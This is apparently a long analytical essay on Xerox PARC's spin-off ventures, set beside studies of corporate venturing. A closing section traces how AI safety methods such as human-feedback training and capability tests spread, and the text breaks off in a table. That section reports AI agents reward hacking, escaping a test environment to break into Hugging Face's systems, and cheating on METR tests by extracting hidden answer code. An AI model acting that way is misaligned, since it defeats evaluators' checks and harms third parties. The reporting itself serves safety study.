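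Being close to Xerox also let XTV's partners read a decade of research before they invested, and let Documentum use Xerox's reputation and sales channels to reach large companies. These complementary assets helped most when a venture sold something related to documents. They would have helped a maker of network cards for computer stores much less. Comparing Documentum with an XTV company that had the same backing but kept more of Xerox's business model would help show how much of its success came from this support. LiveWorks comes closest, but it sold expensive hardware that had technical problems.

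Documentum went on growing after Xerox sold out. EMC, a maker of data storage equipment, bought it for $1.7 billion in December 2003.

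## All 35 ventures: how Xerox let them go and which did well

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom took their six cases from Chesbrough's larger survey of all 35 spin-offs, which included failures and little-known companies. The full group is better for finding a general pattern than six chosen cases. It also shows how Xerox changed its policy toward departing researchers three times in those years.

### Which companies counted

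Chesbrough and Rosenbloom give three criteria that a company had to meet:

- The technology began at a Xerox research center, or researchers there had worked on it for at least a year.
- At least one Xerox researcher left with the technology to work for the new company.
- The company was a new legal entity, separate from Xerox, although Xerox might own most of its shares.

PARC was only one of Xerox's research centers. The company opened its first in Webster, New York, in 1960 and later added others in Canada, England and France. Earlier books about Xerox's lost inventions covered only PARC and ended their accounts in 1983.

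The third criterion excludes technology that went to established companies, because its effect on their results would be hard to separate from everything else they did. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the best-known case, Apple, which already existed when it took ideas for the Macintosh from PARC and hired people from Xerox. The survey therefore covers only part of the value that left Xerox.

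Documentum only just qualifies as a PARC spin-off. Its founders came from another company and threw away PARC's code. But Larry Mansinter, who had worked on software at PARC since 1973, took part in the spin-off and was at Documentum when Chesbrough interviewed him in 2000.

Chesbrough interviewed people at both Xerox and the spin-offs, often many years after the events. He first looked for public records from the time, which helped people remember and made self-serving stories easier to catch. He left out information that he could not confirm with a second person, but he acknowledged that some bias remained. A second person's confirmation does not rule out a shared error, since two founders may have repeated the same mistaken story for years.

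Chesbrough and Rosenbloom think the survey is probably close to complete. Any companies it missed were most likely small ones that failed quickly, since those leave the fewest records.

### Four policies toward departing researchers

From 1979 into the early 1980s, Xerox mostly let researchers leave and made little effort to share in what they built. It sold 3Com a license for $1,000, declined to invest in Metaphor and took no shares in Adobe. Its managers had a more urgent problem in the copier business. According to David Kearns, Xerox's share of copier installations fell from 80 percent to 13 percent, and he feared the company might have to close by 1990.

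From about 1983, Xerox negotiated each departure separately. William Spencer, who ran PARC, helped arrange several of these deals. One of them, in partnership with the laser company Spectra-Physics, created SDL, which made laser diodes (small semiconductor lasers). Donald Scifres, the researcher who led SDL, recalled that Xerox put in an additional $1 million and Spectra-Physics $3 million, which gave Spectra-Physics the larger stake. Spencer's account was broadly similar but differed in the details.

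Xerox also let SynOptics and Komag, a maker of magnetic disks, take much of their laboratory equipment with them, so they could start work without first raising money for instruments. Both companies later paid Xerox something for the equipment.

Envos, another spin-off of this period, sold systems for programming in Lisp, a language common in artificial intelligence research. It rejoined Xerox after nine months. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reports that employees owned 85 percent of it, so a small Xerox stake did not guarantee success. According to the same report, Xerox had about six spin-offs and joint ventures since 1983. At about one a year, Xerox could treat each as a special case, but the long quarrel over ParcPlace in 1988 showed the risk of doing so.

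The internal fund, Xerox Technology Ventures, replaced these separate negotiations with a standard procedure in 1989. Two of its companies, Documentum and Document Sciences, went public.

From 1996, Xerox kept ventures that seemed to fit its overall strategy and was willing to let the others go. Companies from this period included dpiX and PlaceWare, which sold software for online meetings. Andrew Garman of Xerox New Enterprises expected to need three to five years to decide a company's future. He told strategy+business that venture capitalists had a 50 percent failure rate and that Xerox "should be able to do a lot better than that".

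The arrangement resembled that of Thermo Electron, which had partly spun off 21 publicly traded companies over 15 years. But Thermo Electron's subsidiaries had to be large enough to list on the stock market, while nearly all of Xerox's ventures were years away from that.

Chesbrough thinks this last policy let Xerox withdraw gracefully from fields it considered marginal, but gave up whatever they might have earned. Fit with Xerox's strategy was a sensible test of whether Xerox should run a business itself, but a poor test of whether it should keep shares, since that depended on what the business might be worth to someone else.

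### What the ventures were worth

According to Chesbrough, most of the 35 ventures did not succeed and a few became very valuable. The number of successes depends on how success is defined. Metaphor, for instance, found customers but its investors lost money, and SynOptics grew quickly but did not stay independent.

On June 20, 2000, 3Com had a market value of about $17 billion, Adobe more than $15 billion and Xerox about $13 billion. Together, the two spin-offs were worth roughly two and a half times as much as Xerox.

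That $32 billion averages more than $900 million for each of the 35 ventures, nearly three times Documentum's value when it went public. Hardly any of the companies were worth close to that average. If someone had invested the same amount in every venture, their return would have depended almost entirely on the few big winners.

Much of the $17 billion figure for 3Com came from its stake in Palm, a maker of handheld computers whose business had nothing to do with PARC or Ethernet. 3Com had acquired Palm along with U.S. Robotics and still owned most of its shares in June 2000.

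SDL would change the total even more. In July 2000 JDS Uniphase, which made parts for fiber-optic networks, agreed to buy SDL for shares worth about $41 billion, more than 3Com and Adobe combined. By the time the purchase closed in February 2001, those shares had lost more than half their value. The two or three companies that dominate the total vary with the date.

The date of the comparison, June 2000, also favored the ventures, because technology shares were still close to their peak and Xerox was heading into serious trouble. By the end of 2001 Xerox was losing money and preparing to make PARC an independent company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xerox to Spin Off Research Center*. PARC's budget of $70 million a year had become more than Xerox could afford alone.

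3Com is no longer a separate company, and Xerox announced in January 2016 that it would split up, according to eWeek. Adobe has since become many times more valuable than Xerox. The comparison would look even worse for Xerox today than it did in 2000, but it would rest on Adobe alone.

These figures don't measure what Xerox lost by letting the ventures go, because outside investors, new employees and later acquisitions produced much of the value, and Xerox might not have made the same choices. Xerox also profited from some of the research it kept. Digital Tonto's *We Need to Rethink the Myth of Macintosh and Xerox PARC* argues that the laser printer alone repaid the cost of PARC many times over.

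The same article quotes Chesbrough's 2003 book, *Open Innovation*, which compares some of the spin-offs to ugly ducklings and calls their success "largely unforeseen—and unforeseeable". This is somewhat at odds with his other argument, that Xerox's managers missed the spin-offs' potential because they were thinking about copiers. If nobody could have foreseen that 3Com or Adobe would succeed, the managers' focus on copiers was not the reason they missed it.

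The two claims can be reconciled. Perhaps nobody could have picked the winners in advance, but Xerox's managers may still have been wrong to assume that technology with no use in their own business had little value anywhere. They could have kept a small stake in every venture without having to pick winners. Five percent of 3Com and Adobe would have been worth $1.6 billion in June 2000, about an eighth of Xerox's own value. To end up with five percent, Xerox would have had to start with a larger stake, since later share issues would have diluted it.

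Rich Mironov's *Open Innovation* (2003), a review of the book, describes two mistakes a company can make here: funding a project that fails (a false positive) and rejecting one that would have succeeded (a false negative). Managers at large companies try hard to avoid false positives, because people remember who approved an expensive failure. If most of the 35 ventures failed, Xerox was usually right not to put large sums into them. But its few false negatives were far more costly, because a failed venture can lose only the money invested in it, while a successful one can return hundreds of times as much.

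### Shareholdings, boards and chief executives

Chesbrough's 2003 study of the same 35 companies asked whether their financial performance depended on who owned and ran them. Chesbrough reports three results:

- Ventures in which Xerox held a larger share at the start tended to do worse.
- Ventures with a higher percentage of venture capitalists on the board tended to do better.
- Ventures with a chief executive from inside Xerox tended to do worse.

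He attributes the first result to the way Xerox managed its spin-offs and not to the shareholding itself. A regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed, is the usual way to separate such explanations. A simple version would be

performance = a + b₁ × (Xerox's share) + b₂ × (venture capitalists' share of board seats) + b₃ × (1 if the chief executive came from Xerox, otherwise 0) + error.

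If b₁ is clearly negative when Xerox's share is the only factor but close to zero once the other two are added, then ventures with a large Xerox stake did worse mainly because they also had Xerox managers and few outside investors on the board. A venture with the same stake but an independent board would have had no particular disadvantage.

Xerox needed to give up its shares in the companies only if owning them did the damage. If its management practices caused the damage, it could have kept the shares and let other people run the companies, an arrangement much like Xerox Technology Ventures. Documentum's success fits the management explanation.

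Chesbrough's interviews suggest that the practices did harm by limiting where ventures looked for customers and products. Under Xerox's management, ventures stayed close to Xerox's own business, while under outside investors they tried a wider range of uses for the technology. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom add that venture capitalists force a company to change its business model once the model is obviously not working, and reward founders well for taking the risk.

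Investors mattered less at Adobe than this suggests. Adobe's backer funded a plan for complete systems, and Gordon Bell and Steve Jobs, both speaking for customers, pushed the company toward licensing. Metaphor also had outside investors, but it kept its first business model for years. So investors do not always force a change, and customers can also push a company to make one.

The meaning of the result on chief executives depends on who counts as an insider. John Warnock, who ran Adobe, and Andrew Ludwick, who ran SynOptics, both came from Xerox. If founders like them count, other insiders must have done badly enough to outweigh two of the group's greatest successes. If the term covers only managers whom Xerox appointed, the result may reflect how Xerox chose them rather than any handicap from having worked there.

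Pay could also explain part of the difference between Xerox's management and outside investors' management. Gompers and Lerner note that people who work for corporate venture funds have backgrounds much like those of independent venture capitalists, but most corporate funds tie much less of their pay to results. Better incentives might therefore have improved Xerox's ventures even with the same people in charge.

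### Why Xerox's stake may stand in for something else

Xerox took larger stakes in later ventures, as the table shows, so the effect of its stake is hard to separate from the effect of a venture's start date.

| Venture | Year it began | Xerox's stake at the start | Years in business by June 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | 1979 | None | 21 |
| Adobe | 1982 | None | 17 |
| SynOptics | 1985 | Some shares, in return for a license | 9, until its merger |
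| Documentum | 1990 | All or nearly all | 10 |
| dpiX | 1996 | Probably about 80 percent, as was usual | 4 |

The early companies started shortly before or after the IBM PC came out, when there were few established suppliers of networks or printing software. They also had many more years to grow. Even if Xerox's management had made no difference, ventures with a large Xerox stake might have looked worse because they were younger and had missed the best years to enter the market.

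Adding the starting year to the regression would help only if some early ventures had large Xerox stakes and some late ventures had small ones, and there cannot have been many of either. Comparing ventures that began within a year or two of each other would be fairer but would leave very few in each group.

Investors may also have chosen the better ventures. In an invented example, 10 of the 35 ventures are promising and have a 50 percent chance of success, while the other 25 have an 8 percent chance. Venture capitalists back eight of the promising ones and four of the others. Even if the investors do nothing to help, about 36 percent of the ventures they back will succeed, compared with 12 percent of the rest.

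Investors sometimes misjudged the ventures. Most of those who heard Metcalfe's plan for 3Com turned it down, while Metaphor raised money easily. Success can also attract investors, because a growing company raises more money and gives up more board seats. A study can reduce this problem by counting investors' board seats when the company starts, before anyone knows how it will do.

Thirty-five ventures is a small sample for separating so many influences. If two things were unrelated, a sample of 35 would still show a correlation stronger than 0.33, positive or negative, about one time in 20. An observed correlation of 0.4 would be consistent with a true one anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.65. These figures assume that the data follow a bell curve, but market values are far from doing so. One company the size of Adobe can change the result a lot unless the researcher uses logarithms or ranks.

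### What the survey can say about business models

The 2003 study is about ownership and management. It does not directly test whether ventures did better when they moved away from Xerox's business model. That would require data on whether each of the 35 ventures changed its model and how well it performed.

The six published cases cannot fill that gap, because Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose them for variety, not to represent all 35. Four of the six created a lot of value, a much higher proportion than among the 35. Both failures among the six had stayed close to Xerox's business model, but Chesbrough and Rosenbloom say that not every venture with a new model succeeded.

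The missing cases could change the conclusion. Suppose 24 of the 35 ventures changed their business model and six of those (25 percent) did well. If none of the 11 that kept Xerox's model did well, the explanation looks strong. If three of the 11 (27 percent) did well, changing the model made no difference. Either way, an author could find four successes that changed their model and two failures that kept Xerox's.

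A successful company also has more time to change its business model. Envos lasted nine months and had little chance to try a second plan, while 3Com was in business for decades. Survivors will therefore be more likely than early failures to have changed their model, even if the changes did nothing to help them survive. A fairer test would take the ventures still operating after, say, two years and compare the later results of those that had changed their model by then with the results of those that had not.

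Chesbrough and Rosenbloom also warn that the best measure of a business model is how well the company does, so one cannot then claim that good business models cause companies to do well. They offer their conclusion as a conjecture for others to test. They think reworking a first plan gives a venture more chances to find a way of making money.

Xerox tended to keep technology that suited its copier business, such as the laser printer, and many of the spin-offs left because Xerox had little interest in what they wanted to do. A technology that could earn a lot of money under Xerox's business model was therefore less likely to end up among the 35, so it is not very surprising that the most successful spin-offs earned their money in other ways. This pattern could appear even if Xerox's managers had judged every proposal correctly from the company's point of view.

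The survey has no matching record of the projects that Xerox kept. The Star and XSoft did poorly inside the company and the laser printer did very well, but those are only three well-known examples. With a full list, one could compare kept and spun-off projects that had looked equally promising when Xerox decided whether to keep them. If the spun-off projects did much better, that would be good evidence that Xerox was undervaluing projects or managing them badly.

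A study of another company comes closer to that design. The article *Open Innovation* (Chesbrough, 2020) cites research on 489 projects inside a large European manufacturer. Projects with substantial outside collaboration earned a better return than those without it. The sample is much larger and includes projects that stayed entirely inside the firm. But managers may have found partners for their best projects, and working with a partner is a much smaller step than leaving to start a company.

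## Other explanations of why technology leaves large firms

The business-model explanation has a logical weakness that studying more ventures would not fix. If success is the only measure of a good business model, then Adobe's good model cannot explain why Adobe did well. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom warn about this circularity.

Researchers could test the business-model explanation by describing business models using features that an observer could record before anyone knows the result. In 1983, for instance, an observer could have noted whether a venture planned to sell a complete system or a single component, and whether it would use its own sales force or resellers. The claim that ventures do better when they sell components through other firms could then be proved wrong. Interleaf found customers for complete publishing systems, which is weak evidence against that claim.

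Chesbrough and Rosenbloom make only the weaker conjecture that revising a first business model may improve a venture's chances. A single venture that revised its model and still lost money wouldn't refute it. A better test would take ventures that looked equally promising on the same date and compare those that later revised their models with those that didn't. If the ventures that revised their models did no better, that would be evidence against the conjecture.

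Such a group is hard to find. Ventures usually change their plans when the plans are going badly, so a simple comparison could make revision look harmful even if it helps. Survivors also have more time to revise, which biases the comparison in favor of revision. The most useful cases would be ventures that had to change for a reason unrelated to their prospects, such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

Even if the conjecture correctly explains why some ventures did well after leaving Xerox, it doesn't settle why Xerox let the technology go.

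### Four rival theories

The economist David Teece, in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), argued that inventors often lose the profits to whoever owns the complementary assets, especially when the invention is easy to copy. If it is hard to copy, the inventor can license it and still profit. On this view, a firm should keep the technologies that its own factories and sales force can exploit and let the others go. Xerox's managers could have known exactly what an Ethernet card was worth and still concluded that another company should sell it.

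Rosenbloom and Clayton Christensen proposed a different explanation in *Explaining the Attacker's Advantage* (1995), seven years before Rosenbloom's paper with Chesbrough. They studied makers of computer disk drives. Established firms kept up with even very difficult technical changes when their existing customers wanted the result. They fell behind when a new kind of drive appealed first to other customers, as smaller drives did to the makers of smaller computers. By this explanation, a large firm should succeed with radical technology as long as its best customers want it.

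Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson, in *Disagreements and Intra-Industry Spinoffs* (2010), instead attribute spinoffs to honest differences of opinion. People in a firm have incomplete information and reach different views about what it should do. Those who lose the argument leave if they think their own plan is worth the cost of starting a company. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be biased, and the people who leave may turn out to be wrong. If it is right, departures should cluster around disputed decisions and changes of leadership.

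Bruno Cassiman and Masako Ueda argue in *Optimal Project Rejection and New Firm Start-ups* (2006) that a firm can be right to reject a profitable project. The firm can develop only a limited number of projects at once, so it should wait for ones that suit what it already has.

Suppose a firm has one development team, and a researcher proposes a project that would earn $4 million. If the team takes it on, it can do nothing else that year. There is a 50 percent chance that a project closer to the firm's main business, worth $12 million, will turn up during the year. Waiting earns $6 million on average, which is more than the certain $4 million, so the firm should refuse. The researcher has no better project to wait for, so it makes sense for the researcher to leave and earn the $4 million elsewhere.

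Half the time, no better project appears. The firm then has nothing to show for the year while its former employee prospers. Outsiders will probably call the refusal a blunder, even though it was the right decision given what the managers knew.

The firm could do even better by asking for a quarter of the new company, which would add $1 million whether or not the better project turned up. The example therefore justifies refusing to develop a technology, but it does not explain why Xerox failed to take shares in 3Com or Adobe.

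A firm may also refuse a project because it would hurt an existing product. *Corporate Venture Capital in the Context of Corporate Innovation* (Chesbrough and Tucci, 2002) describes a model by Thomas Hellmann in which a company rationally pays more for start-ups that help its business and less for those that threaten it. 3Com's card for the IBM PC helped Xerox by spreading Ethernet, but also threatened it by making a rival to the Star more useful.

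The table sets these theories beside the business-model explanation.

| Explanation | Prediction | Xerox case that fits | Xerox case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant logic | Managers undervalue technology that would earn money in an unfamiliar way | The Star, which Xerox sold through its copier organization | 3Com's PC card, which IBM also rejected |
| Missing complementary assets | A firm keeps what its own factories and sales force can exploit | The laser printer | Document software, which Xerox's sales force could sell but Xerox never shipped |
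| Customers' wishes | A firm develops what its best customers want | PostScript, which caught on with page designers | SynOptics's hubs, which solved a problem in large offices |
| Disagreement | People who lose an argument leave soon afterwards | Adobe, after a year of debate over Interpress | Documentum, whose founders came from outside |
| Rational rejection | A firm refuses projects that would displace or damage better ones | An open Interpress, which would have helped rival printer makers | 3Com's license, for which Xerox took $1,000 and no shares |

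Adobe fits almost every row of the table, so a famous case like this one is not enough to show which theory is right. Studies of many companies are more useful for comparing the theories, but they usually record a start-up's industry and seldom how it earns money.

### Do large, established firms lose more people?

*Entrepreneurial Spawning* (Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2005) sets out two hypotheses about why employees leave to start companies. The "Xerox view" is that they leave because large bureaucratic employers will not fund their ideas. The "Fairchild view" is that young companies show their employees how to start a business and introduce them to investors, suppliers and customers. These companies may also attract people who are more willing to take risks. The second view is named after Fairchild Semiconductor, which eight engineers founded after leaving another chip company. Of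 the 67 firms that entered the semiconductor industry between 1957 and 1976, at least 23 had a founder who had worked at Fairchild.

The researchers collected data on 15,297 founders and early executives of 5,112 start-ups that had raised venture capital, and looked up where they had worked before. They compared 1,370 public companies that held patents in computing, communications, drugs or medicine. Between 1986 and 1999, 515 of these companies lost at least one person to such a start-up.

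After allowing for size, patents and other differences, they found that companies headquartered in Silicon Valley produced about 38 percent more start-ups, and those in Massachusetts 24 percent more, than companies outside these two main venture capital regions. Companies that had once raised venture capital produced 23 percent more than those that had not, and companies in a single line of business about 20 percent more than diversified ones. Large firms produced many start-ups in total but few for their size. Firms with up to 100 employees produced 32.7 a year per million employees, compared with fewer than five for firms with more than 10,000.

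This evidence favors the Fairchild view and makes Xerox look less typical of where start-ups come from. Xerox lost many founding teams (29, tied for ninth place), but IBM lost 70 and Sun, a much younger company, lost 55.

The results also point to location, a cause largely unrelated to Xerox's copier business. PARC was in Palo Alto, surrounded by venture capitalists and young companies, so its researchers had unusually good opportunities to leave. Gompers and colleagues classified companies by where they were headquartered, which puts Xerox outside Silicon Valley even though PARC was inside it. Some of the start-ups they attribute to Xerox's type of company may therefore be better explained by PARC's location.

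They also tested whether established firms mainly lose ideas far from their own business, as one would expect if managers overlook unfamiliar ideas. For each start-up, they measured the share of the former employer's patents that were in fields typical of the start-up's industry, giving more weight to the most common fields. The average score was 27 percent. Compared with start-ups from companies outside Silicon Valley and Massachusetts, those from Silicon Valley companies scored about 5 percentage points lower and those from Massachusetts companies about 8 points lower. So companies outside the two regions, the group that includes Xerox, tended to lose ventures closer to their own business.

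That counts only moderately against the dominant-logic explanation. But start-ups from larger companies were less closely related to their former employers, as the explanation would predict. Gompers and colleagues think this pattern is largely mechanical, presumably because a big company has patents in so many fields that any one start-up matches only a few of them.

A bigger limitation for the question about Xerox is that the study counts people, whether or not they took any technology with them. The results changed little when the researchers counted only scientists, engineers and the start-ups' top leaders, but even a scientist may leave to work on something new. The study also did not measure how well the start-ups did, so Chesbrough and Rosenbloom could be right about why some spin-offs succeeded even if Xerox was an unusual source of them.

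The "Xerox view" also combines several explanations. Gompers and colleagues include the possibilities that managers cannot judge unfamiliar ideas (dominant logic) and that they may wisely stick to what the firm does best (rational rejection). The finding that large, diversified firms produce relatively few start-ups therefore counts against both.

### What happens when a firm does more research

Babina and Howell (2024), in *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, tested whether more of a firm's employees left to start companies after the firm raised its research spending. Comparing each firm with itself controls for lasting differences between firms, such as those between Google and Walmart.

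Babina and Howell used US Census records that follow workers from one employer to the next, covering public companies' sites in 31 states from 1990 to 2005. They counted employees who, within three years, were among the five highest earners at a new firm, a group that includes founders and important early staff. About 1.3 percent of employees made such a move. When a firm doubled its research spending, the rate rose by 8.4 percent, to about 1.4 percent. They found no measurable effect on moves to established firms in general, or on how many people stayed or stopped working.

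The effect on any one site is small, but they estimate that larger increases in research spending led to a total of 8,291 additional start-ups, or 7.7 percent of all those that employees in the data founded. These start-ups tended to be in a different industry from the former employer. Doubling the employer's research spending also raised a start-up's chance of getting venture capital by about a third, from a base of 2 percent.

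Babina and Howell think the most likely reason is that research produces unexpected ideas, some of which are worth little to the firm that paid for them. Developing those ideas would pull the firm away from its main business. Letting employees take them can also help a firm recruit good researchers and get their best work. Their example is two Google employees who left in 2006 to found WeatherBill, which used artificial intelligence to price insurance for farmers. By contrast, Google sued when an important employee working on its self-driving cars went to Uber.

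This could be the further reason missing from the $4 million example. Xerox's managers worried in 1988 that suing departing researchers would make it harder to hire new ones, though there is no sign that this was why Xerox took no shares in 3Com in 1979. Babina and Howell also found that firms with more patents did not have more employees leaving to found companies, which suggests that firms hold on to what they can patent. This fits Xerox less well, because it had four patents on Ethernet and licensed them to 3Com anyway.

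A new technical opportunity might lead a firm to raise its research spending and also lead employees to leave. To rule this out, Babina and Howell looked at changes in research spending caused by changes in tax credits. The estimated effect on departures was about five times as large as when they used all changes in research spending. One explanation they offer is that the research a firm adds because of a tax break is less central to its business, so the firm is less concerned about losing the results. Much of PARC's computing research was also far from Xerox's copier business.

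The study gives some support to the idea that technology leaves when it is worth more outside a firm than inside, but it doesn't show that managers judge this correctly. If they routinely undervalued unfamiliar ideas, those ideas would also end up in start-ups in other industries. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an estimate of what each idea could have earned inside the firm. Babina and Howell also found that the former employers very rarely invested in these start-ups or bought them. That could mean the start-ups had little to offer them, or that many companies miss the same chance to keep a stake that Xerox missed with 3Com and Adobe.

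The 31 states do not include California or Massachusetts, where Gompers and colleagues found the most start-ups. The rate at which people leave could be quite different there.

### Does it help to stay close to the parent?

Gompers and Lerner found that companies did well when they invested near their own business. One might expect the opposite if successful spin-offs had to move away from the parent's business model. They examined 32,364 investments in private companies between 1983 and 1994, including 2,032 by corporate venture funds and 17,067 by independent ones. They counted a corporate investment as a fit if the start-up's work matched a line of business described in the parent's annual report.

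| | Independent funds | All corporate funds | Corporate investments that fit the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up had gone public by spring 1998 | 30.6% | 35.1% | 39.3% |
| Start-up had closed down | 18.7% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Average value of the start-up before the investment | $18.1 million | $28.5 million | $26.9 million |

Once Gompers and Lerner allowed for the start-up's age, industry, location and stage, corporate investments did better than other investments only when there was a fit. They estimated that the odds of going public were about 1.7 times as high for corporate investments with a fit as for those without one.

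These results support Teece's emphasis on complementary assets. A parent that knows the business can choose better companies and give them more help. Documentum, for example, used Xerox's research and sales channels. Chesbrough and Tucci cite similar evidence from Eric von Hippel's research in the 1970s, which found that new ventures inside large firms were much more likely to succeed if the parent already had experience of the market. Experience with the technology mattered less. Xerox knew Ethernet's technology better than anyone, but it understood companies that struggled to manage their documents much better than it understood people who bought PCs in computer stores.

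In a comment published with Gompers and Lerner's study, Michael Weisbach warned against reading the figures as profits. Corporate funds may prefer safer and better companies and pay more for them, which is consistent with the valuations in the table. A fund that pays a high price can lose money even if the company goes public.

The results are compatible with much of what Chesbrough and Rosenbloom say, because a start-up can be close to its parent's market and still earn money in a new way. Documentum, for example, would count as a fit with Xerox, although it left the hardware to other firms. Most of the start-ups in the sample probably had no technology from the corporation that invested in them, so they are only a rough guide to spin-offs.

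Corporate funds also lasted longer when they invested mostly in start-ups close to the parent's business. Measured from first to last investment in the data, these funds lasted an average of 4.4 years, compared with 2.5 years for corporate funds overall and 7.1 years for independent funds. Corporate funds' shorter duration was partly because many had started recently, but the gap remained when Gompers and Lerner allowed for that.

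Older studies that Chesbrough and Tucci review suggest why corporate programs often end early. Managers of established divisions saw successful ventures as competitors for the company's money, and most companies would not pay venture managers more than other managers of the same rank. These pressures resemble the reported resentment of Xerox Technology Ventures. They could make a company give up a promising technology even if its managers knew its value.

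### Old assumptions in new projects

Studies of industries and investments give only indirect evidence of what managers were thinking. Bertels, Koen and Elsum (2015) examined this more directly in six projects at three large companies. Each project required changes to at least two parts of the company's usual business model. Four were generally considered successes inside their companies, and two were considered failures. The researchers reconstructed what each team had believed from 32 interviews and from business plans and financial projections written at the time.

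The number of changes a product required did not distinguish the successes from the failures. A hospital drug-delivery system developed by Flexilis (a pseudonym) required new customers, new suppliers, partly new sales channels and a different way of making the product, and it reached sales of $15–20 million a year. A paint ingredient from another company, Ager, required fewer changes. But Ager was used to producing in very large volumes, and sales of the ingredient grew slowly. Several years of small-scale production eliminated the profit margin, and Ager dropped the product when sales were $1.25 million a year.

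Bertels and Koen conclude that projects failed when teams unknowingly carried over assumptions from the main business about sales channels, costs, profit per unit and how quickly stock would sell. This is close to what Chesbrough and Rosenbloom say about Xerox, but it is based on companies outside the copier business.

Still, Bertels and Koen studied only six projects, and they deliberately chose both successes and failures. Their cases cannot overturn a Bain & Company study they cite, which covered 154 companies and found that the chance of success fell to 10 percent for products just two steps from the core business. The circularity problem also applies here, though less strongly, because it is easier to call an assumption false once the project has failed. The successful teams may also have had false assumptions about things that turned out not to matter.

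If the findings are correct, they weaken the case for moving such projects out of the parent company. All four successful projects stayed inside large companies whose teams changed the business model where it mattered.

*Cool Again! Spin-Outs and the Rejuvenation of Old-Timers* (Cirillo, Valentini and Brusoni, 2011) suggests that leaving a large firm can change what inventors work on. It used patents from 1975 to 2008 to compare 136 inventors who joined Xerox spin-offs with 226 of their co-inventors who stayed. Those who left did more of their later inventing in new technical fields, and the effect was larger for people who had been at Xerox longer.

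On its own, the move into new fields is weak evidence that Xerox's habits had held these inventors back. The spin-offs made different products from Xerox, so their inventors would be expected to patent different things, and more adventurous inventors may have been more likely to leave. Cirillo and colleagues tried to correct statistically for differences between those who left and those who stayed. The difference between long-serving and newer inventors is more persuasive, because a change of product would affect both groups. It fits the idea that years inside a successful company narrow what people look for. However, it concerns how inventors choose technical problems, while Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's argument is about how managers judge whether a product could earn money.

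## How four AI safety methods reached developers

Some of Xerox's inventions reached customers through Xerox, some through spin-offs, and some through companies that had only seen or read about PARC's work. AI safety methods, which make AI systems behave as intended or check whether they do, have spread in the same ways. Their most important users are the few companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

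### Training on human feedback

People often can't write down exactly what they want an AI system to do, even if they recognize it when they see it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Jan Leike of DeepMind and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, made in less than an hour. The researchers, who worked on safety, worried that a powerful system with a badly specified goal would pursue it literally.

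OpenAI later used the method on language models, which generate text. First, people write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, the model gives several answers to each request and people rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these rankings to give every answer a score, r. It predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

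e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

In the last step, the language model answers new requests and changes in whatever way raises its scores. But the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a language model that does nothing but chase its scores drifts toward strange text that scores well and that people dislike. OpenAI therefore had the model maximize

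r − β log(p_new / p_old),

where p_new is the probability that the model now gives to its answer and p_old is the probability it gave before this step. The number β sets how heavily the model pays for moving away from its earlier behavior.

OpenAI used the method in its own products. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3, which was trained only to continue text, with InstructGPT, a set of versions also trained on human feedback. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 percent of the time. The additional training took less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

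OpenAI selected and instructed the raters, about 40 contractors, and most of the requests came from its customers. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the method pleased customers than that it made models safe. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers in January 2022, and trained ChatGPT, released that November, in nearly the same way. Like Xerox's laser printer, the method suited the business of the company that paid for the research, so it didn't need a spinoff to reach the market.

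OpenAI paid for the feedback as a cost of making its product. It hired the contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies labeled data. Supplying such data became a large business of its own. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, although ranking chatbot answers was only part of Scale's work.

Developers now combine human rankings with other kinds of feedback. In 2022 Anthropic had a model compare answers using written principles, which replaced many human judgements about harm. Much of the newer training in mathematics and programming rewards answers that pass automatic checks, such as tests of a program. Developers publish too little about their current training to show how much human feedback they still use.

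Automatic rewards raise the worry of 2017 again, because a model may earn the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes a prominent case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

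Most of the evidence that developers adopted training on human feedback comes from the developers themselves. This is less of a concern than if it came from a company selling the method, because developers use the method and can report that firsthand.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. A team there led by Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, began testing models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude. It tested whether either model could obtain money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down, and concluded in findings published in March 2023 that neither could.

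ARC announced in September 2023 that the team would become independent. That December, the team became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a separate nonprofit.

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses what a model can do in terms of how long the same work takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of software tasks, gives the model the same tasks and fits a curve to its results. The curve has the form

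P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h. With a horizon of 8 hours and k equal to 1, it would complete 89 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks.

This measurement is becoming unreliable for the most capable models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the tests or used methods the instructions ruled out, and in one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how the cheating attempts are counted.

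| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
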